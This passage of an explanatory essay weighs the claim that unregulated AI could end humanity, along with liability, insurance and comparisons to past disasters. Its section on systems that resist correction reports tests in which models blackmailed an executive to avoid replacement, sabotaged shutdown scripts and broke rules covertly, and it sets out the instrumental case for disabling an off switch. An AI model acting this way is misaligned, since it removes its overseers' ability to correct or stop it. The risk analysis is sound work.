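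Cyber insurance is an encouraging example for ordinary losses, but the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) estimates that it covers only 1% of global economic losses from cyber incidents. At the same rate, insurers would pay $1 billion of a $100 billion AI disaster. A shortage of insurers isn't to blame, because growth in cyber insurance has stalled even though cover has become cheaper and easier to buy. Small and medium-sized firms are the most underinsured, which fits Shavell's prediction that firms with few assets have little reason to buy cover, though some may not know that they need it.

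Trout and colleagues are also hopeful, and think insurers could offer AI policies with limits in the billions by 2030 if they work together on incident data, safety standards and testing. But they advise insurers to exclude risks that nobody can yet insure, such as losses from the failure of an upstream model provider. A business could then have cover for its own AI agent's mistakes but not for its losses when a faulty model from Anthropic or OpenAI hits thousands of businesses at once.

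## The claim that unregulated AI could end the human race

The most extreme version of the argument concerns a disaster that kills everyone. Unlike a $10 trillion disaster, it would leave no survivors to receive whatever developers and insurers could pay. AI researchers disagree sharply about whether AI could cause such a disaster, and loose wording has made the disagreement harder to follow.

### Where the claim comes from

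The fear that AI could end the human race predates the technology. Samuel Butler wrote about the danger of machines in 1863. In a 1951 lecture quoted in Kovac's 2020 book, Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said he expected thinking machines to overtake "our feeble powers" before long and, at some stage, to take control.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig included a modern version of this claim in their widely used textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. In the 2003 edition, the chapter *Philosophical Foundations* lists six worries about developing AI, starting with lost jobs and ending with "The success of AI might mean the end of the human race." The chapter presents this as a possibility the field should consider and does not estimate its probability.

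Russell (2019) devoted *Human Compatible* to the idea. He recalls telling an audience at a London art gallery in 2013 that success in creating superintelligent AI would be the biggest event in human history, "and perhaps the last". He also recalls that the first edition of the AI textbook he co-wrote, published in 1995, discussed good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusions.

Neither warning mentions regulation, and "unregulated" appears to be Kovac's addition. Kovac's 2021 article cites the opening of *Human Compatible*, where Russell worries about AI succeeding, whether or not it is regulated. The link to regulation is clearer in Kovac's book, where Kovac relies on a 2017 speech by Elon Musk and argues that a failure to regulate before anything goes wrong "might indeed be a fatal one".

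Russell has since made the link himself in an interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025). He describes an unnamed AI company boss's view that a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl is "the best we can hope for", because nothing less would bring regulation. Russell adds that without regulation, the world is heading for a much bigger disaster, the end of humanity. He reports the executive's view second-hand, so the interview is better evidence of his own view than of what AI executives believe.

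### What "unregulated" could mean

If "unregulated" means that no safety law applies, the claim no longer describes Europe, where the AI Act is in force. The claim also implies that a good enough law would remove most of the danger, which is true only if regulators know what to require.

"Unregulated" could instead mean that nobody effectively controls the system. This is closer to what worries Russell, who defines the problem of control as keeping "absolute power over machines that are more powerful than us". A developer might keep full control of its system in a country with no AI law, or obey every law and still lose control because nobody knows how to keep it.

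A third possibility is that competitors can't coordinate. The boss in Russell's story fears a disaster but believes that anyone who tried to slow down or leave the race would be replaced. David Krueger, an AI researcher who helped set up the British government's AI safety institute, wants governments to end the race by law, according to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*. If competition is the problem, a strict law in one country might only move the race to another.

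The claim is most plausible when all of these are missing. Even without a technical solution of their own, regulators could address the danger with a law that stopped every competitor from running a system until someone could show how to control it, but not with one that only required warning labels.

### A system that resists correction

In the best-known extinction scenario, a developer builds a very capable system whose goals are slightly wrong. Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* argues that any near-term attempt to give an AI agent human values would produce a flawed copy of those values, and that the flaws matter more as the system becomes more able to change the world. Some developers may not try to give a system human values, because they want one that wins wars or maximises profits.

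An AI system could resist correction without hating anyone or fearing death, because being switched off would stop it from finishing its task. Suppose an agent scores 100 points for finishing a task and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off first. Its expected score is 90. If it can disable the switch without losing points, its expected score rises to 100, whatever the task is. Money, computing power and copies of itself would also help with almost any task. Researchers call these instrumental goals because they help the system reach other goals.

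In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith assigned a probability to each premise of a similar argument, assuming that the earlier premises were true.

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| Developers can build highly capable AI that plans and acts | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
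| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until people permanently lose power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

These probabilities multiply to about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. The result depends heavily on the two premises he rated at 40%. Raising both to 80% would give about 21%, and lowering both to 10% would give about 0.3%. His estimate for extinction alone would be lower, because "existential catastrophe" also includes a permanent loss of power that people survive.

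There is good evidence that AI systems sometimes resist correction in tests. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic's researchers gave 16 models from several developers access to a fictional company's emails. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of trials. But the researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other options, and they knew of no such blackmail in real use. According to CBS News, Anthropic now warns investors in its share-offering document that models could blackmail people or "resist shutdown".

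Some AI models that appear to resist shutdown may have misunderstood their instructions. Palisade Research, a non-profit group, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind then repeated the test with instructions that made clear that shutdown took priority over the task, and the model complied every time. In later tests, Palisade still found that some models interfered with shutdown after explicit instructions not to. A model that misunderstands its instructions is easier to fix than one that schemes, but either would be dangerous if it controlled a power station.

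Training can reduce the problem. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reported in 2025 that special training cut o3's rate of covert rule-breaking from 13% to 0.4% in their tests. The model also became better at noticing when it was being tested, so it may have broken fewer rules partly for that reason. The break-ins of 2026 showed that agents can cross boundaries on real computers as well as in simulated offices.

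Russell proposes a more basic solution, which is to make the machine unsure what people want. Suppose an agent thinks an action has a 60% chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 40% chance of losing them 10. Going ahead gains the owner 2 points on average. If the agent instead lets the owner decide, and the owner blocks the action only when it would do harm, the average gain is 6. The agent therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch. This reason disappears if the agent is certain the action is good, and it weakens if the agent thinks its owner makes many mistakes. Developers have not shown that they can build this doubt into their most capable models.

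Others doubt that any method could guarantee control. Kovac cites Alfonseca and colleagues' *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2021), which uses computability theory, the mathematics of what programs can and can't compute. The paper shows that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether running it would harm people. This result is weaker than the title suggests, because engineers may still be able to verify a particular program and can refuse to run any that they can't verify.

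The evidence is weakest for the last steps, from misbehaviour to taking power and from taking power to killing everyone. None of the agents in the known incidents kept power when people were determined to take it away.

### Weapons that could kill everyone

AI could also help people who want to kill on a huge scale, even if it does exactly what its users ask. For this to cause human extinction, the AI would have to supply something its users couldn't easily get elsewhere, the weapon would have to be capable of killing everyone despite efforts to stop it, and a group would have to be willing to use it.

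Developers take the first of these seriously. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's share-offering document also warns that people could use its models to develop weapons. But being unable to rule out such help does not show that the model provides it. An attacker would also still need materials and laboratory skill, as Arbel and colleagues concede about the 1918 influenza recipe.

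Killing everyone is far harder than killing a great many people. A plague that killed 99% of the world's 8 billion people would leave 80 million alive. One that killed 99.99% would leave 800,000, spread across islands, ships and remote villages that the disease might never reach.

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer and colleagues at the research organisation RAND examined whether nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate warming of the planet with very powerful greenhouse gases could kill everyone. They thought nuclear war unlikely to do so but could not rule out the other two. In each case, whoever was responsible would have to want everyone dead, avoid detection for a long time and keep going as society collapsed. Few human groups want to die with their victims, so an attempt by people may be more likely to end in a catastrophe that some survive.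 A hostile AI system that could maintain its own machines would have less reason to stop.

### Institutions that stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe how AI could lead to human extinction without attacking people or rebelling. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because these systems depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI could do all these jobs more cheaply, institutions could operate without people's cooperation and would have less reason to look after them.

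People could lose power without anyone wanting them to, because each step could be sensible for whoever takes it. In a hypothetical example, a shipping company replaces its planners with AI agents because its rivals have done so. Its managers then can't follow the agents' decisions, so they leave more decisions to the agents. The government loses the planners' income tax and comes to rely on tax from AI companies, which gives those companies influence over its laws. They use it to remove a rule that requires human supervision, and more firms automate.

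Kulveit and colleagues compare this to oil states. A government that gets most of its money from oil needs its citizens' consent less than one that depends on their taxes. It may still treat them well, but they have less leverage if it doesn't.

Courts would be affected too. If companies used AI to write their contracts and fight their lawsuits, and courts used AI to keep up with the number of cases, a person with a complaint might need an expensive AI system just to understand the law, even though they would still have the legal right to sue. There might also be no human judge who knew enough to question the result.

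Liability law is especially hard to apply to this route because most of the steps would be lawful. The shipping company owes its former planners no damages for replacing them with a cheaper system, and no court could say which of ten million replacements caused people to lose their influence. The threat of damages would do almost nothing to prevent that loss, even if every AI developer could pay any award.

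There is some evidence for the early steps. According to CBS News, Anthropic uses its own models to help build their successors and has warned investors that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. It also warned that one model could pass its flaws to the next in ways that would be hard to detect.

The treatment of pensioners is a good reason to doubt the later steps of the argument. Most pensioners do no paid work, yet governments in many rich countries treat them generously because they vote and own property. People who lost their jobs to AI could keep their votes and property, and could vote to tax AI companies and share the proceeds. They might also have their own AI systems to advise them. One reply, based on Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning, is that pensioners live in states that still depend on other people's work. No modern state has yet had to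 decide how to treat its citizens when it needs almost none of them to work.

The argument also has a gap between losing influence and dying out. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Nobody set out to get rid of them, but tractors and lorries did their work more cheaply. Unlike horses, people can own land and vote to protect themselves. They might keep enough property to live comfortably without any real influence, which would be a terrible loss of freedom but not extinction. This route is the most relevant to economic and legal systems, and the loss of influence would require fewer new technical abilities than a machine takeover, but the route gives weaker support to the claim that everyone would die.

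### What experts estimate

The largest survey on the subject is Grace and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In late 2023, one group of respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5%. Another group estimated the probability of the same outcome resulting specifically from people being unable to control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10%.

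Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so the second figure should be no higher than the first. Different groups answered the two questions, but the gap suggests that many answers depended on the wording. Only about 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. The question also combined extinction with a loss of power that people would survive.

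The Forecasting Research Institute used a narrower definition in a 2022 tournament, which counted a world population below 5,000 as extinction. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing this by 2100 at 3%. The median for superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, was 0.38%. Those records come mostly from questions that resolve within a few years, so they are a less reliable guide to how accurate superforecasters are about 2100. AI experts know the technology better but may have chosen the field because they expect it to be important.

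Field's smaller 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, helps explain the spread. Of 111 AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek the same kinds of power. So some of those who dismiss the danger may not know one of the main arguments for it. These surveys show that concern about catastrophe is common among AI researchers, but they are poor evidence for any particular probability of extinction.

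Developers' warnings deserve similar caution. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They know their systems better than outsiders do, and companies rarely describe their own products this way. But such warnings also make the products sound powerful, which can attract investors.

### The case against

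The fullest opposing case is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to transform society as electricity did, over decades and under human control. They argue that a better model changes the world only after companies build products with it and people and organisations then change how they work.

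That delay gives people time to notice problems, and it tends to be longest where mistakes are most dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool from the health-records company Epic that was supposed to predict sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. One of the signs it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it looked good in testing but was much less useful to doctors who did not yet know that a patient was ill. Such failures make hospitals more cautious about the next tool, but they also show that a serious flaw can survive testing, which supports the other side of the argument.

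Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. A system may be brilliant at planning, but it can't launch missiles unless someone connects it to them. They expect that a system will have to work reliably on less important tasks before anyone trusts it with critical ones. A system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail long before then. Developers can limit what an agent may do and keep people in charge of important decisions, so safety doesn't depend on giving the agent perfect values.

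Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, doubts that today's language models can lead to human-level intelligence. They learn mainly by predicting text, and he argues that this gives them a poor understanding of the physical world and little ability to plan. He also rejects the idea that an intelligent machine would naturally want to dominate people. The writer Erik Larson goes further. As Campanella (2024) explains, Larson thinks human intelligence can't be reduced to calculation and problem solving, so AI will never truly achieve it.

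*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025), a philosophy chapter, finds too little reason to believe that anyone is close to building a superintelligence that could solve humanity's major problems. If that is right, claims that a superintelligence will soon destroy humanity deserve equal scepticism, because they assume the same extraordinary abilities.

Some critics also object that the argument assumes the powers it needs to prove. If "superintelligence" means a system that can outwit everyone at everything, then people couldn't stop it by definition. Supporters of the argument would still need evidence that someone can build such a system, and that its intelligence would be enough to overcome armies, power cuts and a shortage of spare parts.

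*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, replies with historical precedents for thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong. In 1532, for instance, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with fewer than 200 men, which can be explained without assuming magical powers. Such cases are good evidence that a small group with better weapons and local allies can overthrow a large state, but much weaker evidence about extinction, because conquerors wanted living subjects to rule and tax.

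Russell answers the view that superintelligence is too far off to matter with an example from physics. In a speech on 11 September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of the speech the next morning and then, on a walk, thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that a leading expert can be badly wrong about what is impossible, though many supposedly impossible machines never did work. Russell wrote in 2019 that superintelligence needed several more breakthroughs and was unlikely within the next few years.

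LeCun's doubts are also mostly about current methods. He expects machines to match people eventually by other means, so the long-term danger would remain even if he is right about language models. Agents built on language models can already break into companies' computers, however little they understand about the physical world.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on people keeping their restrictions on AI while competitors drop theirs. Hospitals have strong reasons to move slowly, but an AI developer using agents to write its next model does not have to wait for anyone else to adopt them. OpenAI also gave capable agents access to tools they could misuse before it knew how to contain the agents. Their account fits hospitals better than AI laboratories, where a loss of control would probably begin. Still, it gives good reasons to think that many more things would have to go wrong before an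 AI that escaped a laboratory could end the human race.

### What extinction would cost

Many American agencies value preventing a death at a little over $10 million. They base such figures on small risks. For example, if workers demand an extra $1,000 a year to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed, 10,000 of them together receive $10 million for one expected death. At $10 million each, the loss of 8 billion lives would amount to $80,000 trillion, about 160 times the world's total wealth of roughly $500 trillion.

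No one could pay that, and no one would be left to receive the payment or to order it. Any payment for the risk would have to come before the disaster.

The sum can still help people decide how much to spend on prevention, because even tiny probabilities produce large expected losses:

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 8,000 | $80 billion |
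| 0.38% (the median superforecaster) | 30 million | $304 trillion |
| 3% (the median AI expert in the same tournament) | 240 million | $2.4 quadrillion |

The $10 million figure is open to dispute. It reflects what Americans would pay to avoid small risks, and poorer people can't pay as much. At a worldwide average of $2 million, the expected loss from a one-in-a-million chance falls to $16 billion. But many people would object to valuing a life in Malawi at less than one in Michigan. The figure is also a poor guide to what people would pay to avoid certain death, since someone with $60,000 couldn't pay $10 million to stay alive. It makes more sense to think of the $80 billion as $10 from each person in the world to remove a one-in-a-million risk.

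The $80 quadrillion figure covers only people alive today. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and philosophers disagree about whether that is a loss to anyone. If it is, the figure could be far too low.

The probability is an even bigger problem. No one can measure a one-in-a-million chance of something that has never happened, and a guess could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction. It also matters whether the chance applies to the whole century or to each new model. If it applied to each model and developers released 1,000 of them, the total risk would be about one in a thousand, with an expected loss of $80 trillion.

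If the expected loss is $80 billion, a precaution that halves the risk is worth at most $40 billion, and one that doesn't reduce the risk is worth nothing, however sensible it sounds. The benefits of AI count too. A system that saved 8,000 lives through better medicine would offset a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, if lives saved can be weighed against expected deaths in this way. Some people reject that comparison because humanity could recover from losing 8,000 people but not from extinction.

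In the earlier invented example, where each billion dollars of care cuts the remaining chance of disaster by about 63%, raising the harm from $1 trillion to $80 quadrillion raises the ideal spending on care from $3.0 billion to only about $14.3 billion. A developer with $1.4 trillion to lose would spend only $3.3 billion, leaving a 0.07% chance of killing everyone. If precautions this effective exist, preventing extinction would be cheap compared with what AI companies already spend on computers. If nobody knows how to make the system safer, extra spending won't help, and the only way to avoid the risk is not to run it.

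## Comparison with nuclear accidents, terrorism, pandemics, financial crises and cyberattacks

No one can check an estimate of the monetary cost of human extinction against experience, but there are records of what past disasters cost. Several cost far more than whoever caused them could pay. AI has something in common with nuclear accidents, terrorism, pandemics, financial crises and cyberattacks, but the shared feature is usually different for each.

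### Nuclear power

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes how reluctant American companies were to build reactors in the 1950s. One accident could have bankrupted them, and insurers were wary of a loss they couldn't predict. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what the industry owes the public after an accident and arranges most of the money in advance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees the industry, and NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* sets out the three layers of the present scheme:

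1. The owner of each reactor site buys $500 million of private insurance.
2. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total.
3. If that runs out, Congress decides whether to provide more.

A 5% surcharge on the second layer can bring the industry's total to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The owners pay their share only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting it all would take nearly seven years. In return for the cap on their liability, they give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation. Ordinary American insurance policies exclude nuclear accidents because this scheme covers them, but no such scheme covers the losses that insurers' new AI exclusions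 leave out.

No American accident has used up the first layer. The costliest, at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares the industry the full cost of the worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims get their money faster and more reliably than through an ordinary lawsuit. Trout (2024), who wants a similar scheme for AI, adds in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that a company can't pay more than it has anyway. A cap well above what the company could afford would therefore do little to weaken its incentive to prevent accidents.

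When an earthquake and tsunami led to three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011, Japanese law made the operator, TEPCO, liable without limit and without proof of fault, but required only ¥120 billion of insurance or other security per site. By April 2025 TEPCO had paid about ¥11.55 trillion, or roughly $80 billion, according to its *Records of Applications and Payouts for compensation of Nuclear Damage* (2025). The required security was about 1% of that. Claims Journal (2022) reports that the government had lent the company ¥10.2 trillion without interest. Unlimited liability entitled victims to compensation, but the state had to provide most of the money.

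The total cost of the Fukushima accident is still uncertain. In 2022, TEPCO estimated it at ¥22 trillion ($150 billion), including the clean-up, and Guava News' *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Estimated to Cost ¥23.4 Trillion* (2026) gives a slightly higher figure. A Japanese think tank cited in CleanTechnica's *Fukushima's Final Costs Will Approach A Trillion Dollars Just For Nuclear Disaster* expected $470 billion to $660 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for an American site that lost three reactors in the same way would be capped at $47.8 billion, which is about 60% of what TEPCO has already paid.

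In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company about ¥13 trillion for failing to prevent the Fukushima disaster. They could never have paid more than a tiny fraction of that sum. A higher court later overturned the order because it found that they could not reasonably have predicted such a large tsunami.

### Terrorism

Trout and colleagues report that the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $14 billion in lives and $42 billion in property, in 2026 dollars, and roughly $150 billion in total when lost output is included. Within two weeks, Congress had limited the airlines' liability to the amount of their insurance. It also created a public fund that paid about $7 billion to the injured and to the families of the dead. Most of the families gave up the right to sue the airlines in exchange, so they were compensated without a court deciding whether the airlines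 had been careless.

Before the September 11 attacks, insurers covered terrorism under ordinary policies without charging separately for it, much as many of them now cover AI. After the attacks they added exclusions, and property premiums rose by about 5%. Many bank loans required the borrower to be insured, so airlines could not fly and work stopped on some large, undamaged construction sites that nobody would insure.

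The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires insurers to offer businesses cover for terrorism and commits the federal government to sharing large losses. Under the terms Congress set in 2019, each insurer first pays losses equal to 20% of its yearly premiums for the types of insurance involved, and the government then pays 80% of the rest, up to an annual limit of $100 billion for the whole programme. For example, an insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $700 million in losses would pay $300 million, and the government would pay $400 million.

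The programme paid no claims in its first two decades. It is good evidence that a government promise can persuade insurers to sell cover again, but no disaster has tested how well it pays claims.

Insurers also find terrorism hard to price because attackers, unlike storms, adapt and seek out weak targets. If a city protects its airports, an attacker may choose its trains instead, so a fall in attacks on airports doesn't mean that the overall danger has fallen.

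### Pandemics

COVID-19 was a far larger disaster than Fukushima or the 2001 attacks. The World Health Organization estimates that about 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would normally have died. Trout and colleagues put the direct health losses in the United States alone at over $10 trillion in 2026 dollars, nine times the surplus of all American property and casualty insurers. Much of that figure is the value placed on lost lives and health, which nobody paid in cash. But governments did pay for much of the economic damage, and Congress approved more than $4 trillion of relief.

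Liability played almost no part in this. Scientists still disagree about whether the virus came from animals or a laboratory, so victims have no clear defendant. Even a laboratory proven to be at fault could not pay a thousandth of the American losses. Many businesses turned to their insurers, but their policies often excluded viruses or covered only physical damage.

People harmed by the vaccines did have an obvious defendant, and manufacturers worried about lawsuits in dozens of countries. The international vaccine programme Covax dealt with this by paying injured people in poorer countries without requiring them to prove fault. Tran thinks no-fault payment could also suit AI, but doubts that the public should fund it, because companies develop AI mainly for profit.

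A virus also differs from a radiation leak in that each infection can cause more infections. The same arithmetic applies to AI agents whose failures cause further failures. A city can end an outbreak by cutting the average number of new infections per case from 1.2 to 0.9.

### The financial crisis of 2008

Before 2008, American lenders gave mortgages to many people who could not afford them. Banks bundled the mortgages into securities and sold them around the world. When house prices fell, nobody was sure which banks held the worst securities, and banks began to lend less to each other. The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008.

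Savers considered the Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund, as safe as a bank account. It had put little more than 1% of its assets into Lehman's debt, but losses on that debt were enough to push its shares below the $1 investors expected to get back. Its investors rushed to withdraw their money, and others pulled hundreds of billions of dollars out of similar funds. Those funds had been lending to ordinary companies, so firms with no connection to mortgages suddenly struggled to borrow.

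Insurance made the crisis worse. The insurer AIG had promised to cover banks' losses on mortgage securities, which made the banks look safer than they were. It could have paid a few of these claims, but not all of them at once. The Federal Reserve lent AIG $85 billion the day after Lehman failed, because AIG's collapse would have passed the losses back to the banks. An insurer that covered thousands of firms against the failure of one AI model could end up in a similar position.

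Congress authorised $700 billion to rescue the financial system, and the rescued firms repaid most of what the government spent, but other people's losses were permanent. American unemployment reached 10% in 2009, and the Government Accountability Office later reported estimates of lost output ranging from several trillion dollars to over $10 trillion. In 2014, Bank of America agreed to pay $16.65 billion over its sale of mortgage securities, which was a record settlement with a single company at the time but less than 0.2% of $10 trillion in lost output.

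### Cyberattacks and climate change

The costliest known cyberattack began in 2017, when Russian military hackers hid malware in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. The malware, NotPetya, soon spread to companies around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, by an American government estimate. The drug maker Merck claimed $1.4 billion, but its insurers refused to pay, arguing that the attack was an act of war. An American appeal court rejected that argument in 2023. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, which was accidental, may have cost several times as much as NotPetya.

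The imagined attacks are much larger. In a 2015 scenario published by the insurance market Lloyd's with Cambridge University, malware damages 50 generators and leaves 93 million Americans without power. This costs the American economy $243 billion, or over $1 trillion in the most severe version. In a 2023 Lloyd's scenario, also produced with Cambridge, hackers disrupt the world's payment systems. The average loss across three levels of severity is $3.5 trillion over five years, and the worst is $16 trillion.

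A cyberattack that caused $3.5 trillion in losses would be about 350 times as costly as NotPetya. Such scenarios are useful for testing whether an insurer would survive, but they assume that the attack succeeds.

Climate change is slower than all of these, and its harm is hard to trace to one defendant. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, sued the German energy company RWE for 0.47% of the cost of protecting his home from a glacial lake, because that was RWE's estimated share of historical industrial emissions. In 2025 a German court dismissed his case because the danger to his house was too small, though it accepted that a large emitter could in principle be liable.

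### Ranking the dangers by probability

We can't tell from past losses which disaster is most likely to come next. The best-known attempt to forecast this is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which produced the 3% and 0.38% estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI mentioned earlier. Between June and October, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. An event counted as a "catastrophe" if it killed more than 10% of humanity within five years.

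The table gives median forecasts for the period up to 2100. The superforecasters' figures and the experts' figure for AI come from Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute. The experts for each hazard specialise in that hazard.

| Hazard | Catastrophe (superforecasters) | Extinction (superforecasters) | Extinction (experts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 3% |
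| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI about five times as likely to cause extinction. Their median forecasts imply that about one AI catastrophe in six would end in extinction, compared with about one nuclear catastrophe in 54. A likely reason, given in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, is that an AI system could hunt down the survivors whom a nuclear war or a plague would miss.

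The experts ranked AI as the most likely cause of both catastrophe and extinction. Their median probability for an AI catastrophe was 12%, 50% higher than for a nuclear one, according to the blog Wash Park Prophet (2023). They gave much higher probabilities of extinction than the superforecasters did, and thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause it. The two groups agreed far less about engineered pathogens, which the experts rated 100 times as dangerous as the superforecasters did.

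The pathogen figures are the weakest. The organisers asked about engineered pathogens only in a separate survey after the tournament, because their funders worried about spreading dangerous information. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a small group of specialists, eight of them graduate students, and warns that they do not represent the field. About 42% of all the experts in the tournament had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement very concerned about extinction.

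How the organisers asked the question may matter even more. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noticed that members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible, but the organisers had not tested this. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument barely changed either side's mind.

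These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. They closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute later checked the 38 questions that had been resolved, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*. On four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had considered 2.3% likely.

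The same check found almost no relationship between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risk, so it doesn't show that the experts were right about extinction too. A follow-up survey is better evidence that the superforecasters' figure for AI is out of date. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2% to 1% when they assumed that AI able to replace human labour arrived by 2070. If AI is arriving faster than they expected, their own answers imply a higher figure.

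### When rare disasters dominate the average

Analysts usually compare hazards by expected loss. This works well for car crashes, but badly when enormous losses are only slightly rarer than large ones, because a few extreme cases then determine the total.

Suppose every disaster of a given kind costs at least $1 billion, and the chance of one costing more than L billion dollars is L^(-a). The exponent a determines how quickly disasters become rarer as their cost rises. If a is 2, a disaster ten times as costly is 100 times as rare. If a is 1, it is ten times as rare, and if a is 0.5, about three times as rare. The table shows the average cost of a disaster under three ceilings on the possible loss. The highest ceiling is the value given earlier for human extinction.

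| Largest possible loss | Average if a = 2 | Average if a = 1 | Average if a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $2bn | $7.9bn | $62bn |
| $500 trillion (the world's wealth) | $2bn | $14bn | $1.4tn |
| $80 quadrillion (human extinction) | $2bn | $19bn | $18tn |

Raising the ceiling makes no practical difference to the average if a is 2, but makes it almost 300 times as large if a is 0.5, even though the smaller disasters haven't changed. With no ceiling, the average is infinite whenever a is 1 or less. Records of past disasters don't give a reliable average either, since a single new disaster can do more damage than all the earlier ones combined. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb found that deaths in past epidemics follow this kind of extreme pattern.

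The economist Martin Weitzman made a related argument about climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Scientists have to estimate from limited data how strongly the climate will respond to greenhouse gases, and their uncertainty makes extreme warming more likely than a bell curve would suggest. Weitzman measured harm by its effect on people's welfare, so losing $1,000 counts for more if the person is poor. In the formulas economists commonly use, this harm grows without limit as people approach having nothing. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" combines these assumptions and arrives at an infinite expected loss, which would mean society should pay almost anything to avoid even a small chance of ruin. He did not take the infinity literally. He argued that the amount society should pay depends on assumptions about the worst outcomes, for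 which there is very little evidence.

William Nordhaus, another economist of climate change, objected that Weitzman gets an infinite answer only by assuming an infinite harm. People accept small risks of death for small rewards, for instance when they drive to a shop, so they can't regard even their own death as infinitely bad. Weitzman's reasoning would also require society to spend almost everything on preventing asteroid strikes and almost everything on climate change.

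Nordhaus's objection removes the infinity, but the average can still be unstable. Every case in the table has a ceiling, yet the results range from $2 billion to $18 trillion. Nobody knows the right value of a for AI, so any single figure for its expected cost depends on a large assumption about disasters that have never happened. This doesn't justify every precaution. A safety rule that prevents many small accidents but no extreme ones would hardly change the average, because the extreme ones dominate it, and a rule that delayed a useful vaccine could make another extreme disaster more likely.

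### Where AI fits

Tran sorts hazards by their complexity and by how long the response takes. A nuclear accident is fairly simple but takes decades to put right, a financial crisis is complex and fast, and environmental damage is complex and slow. AI can fall into any of these groups, but so could electricity, partly because both are technologies and the others are kinds of disaster.

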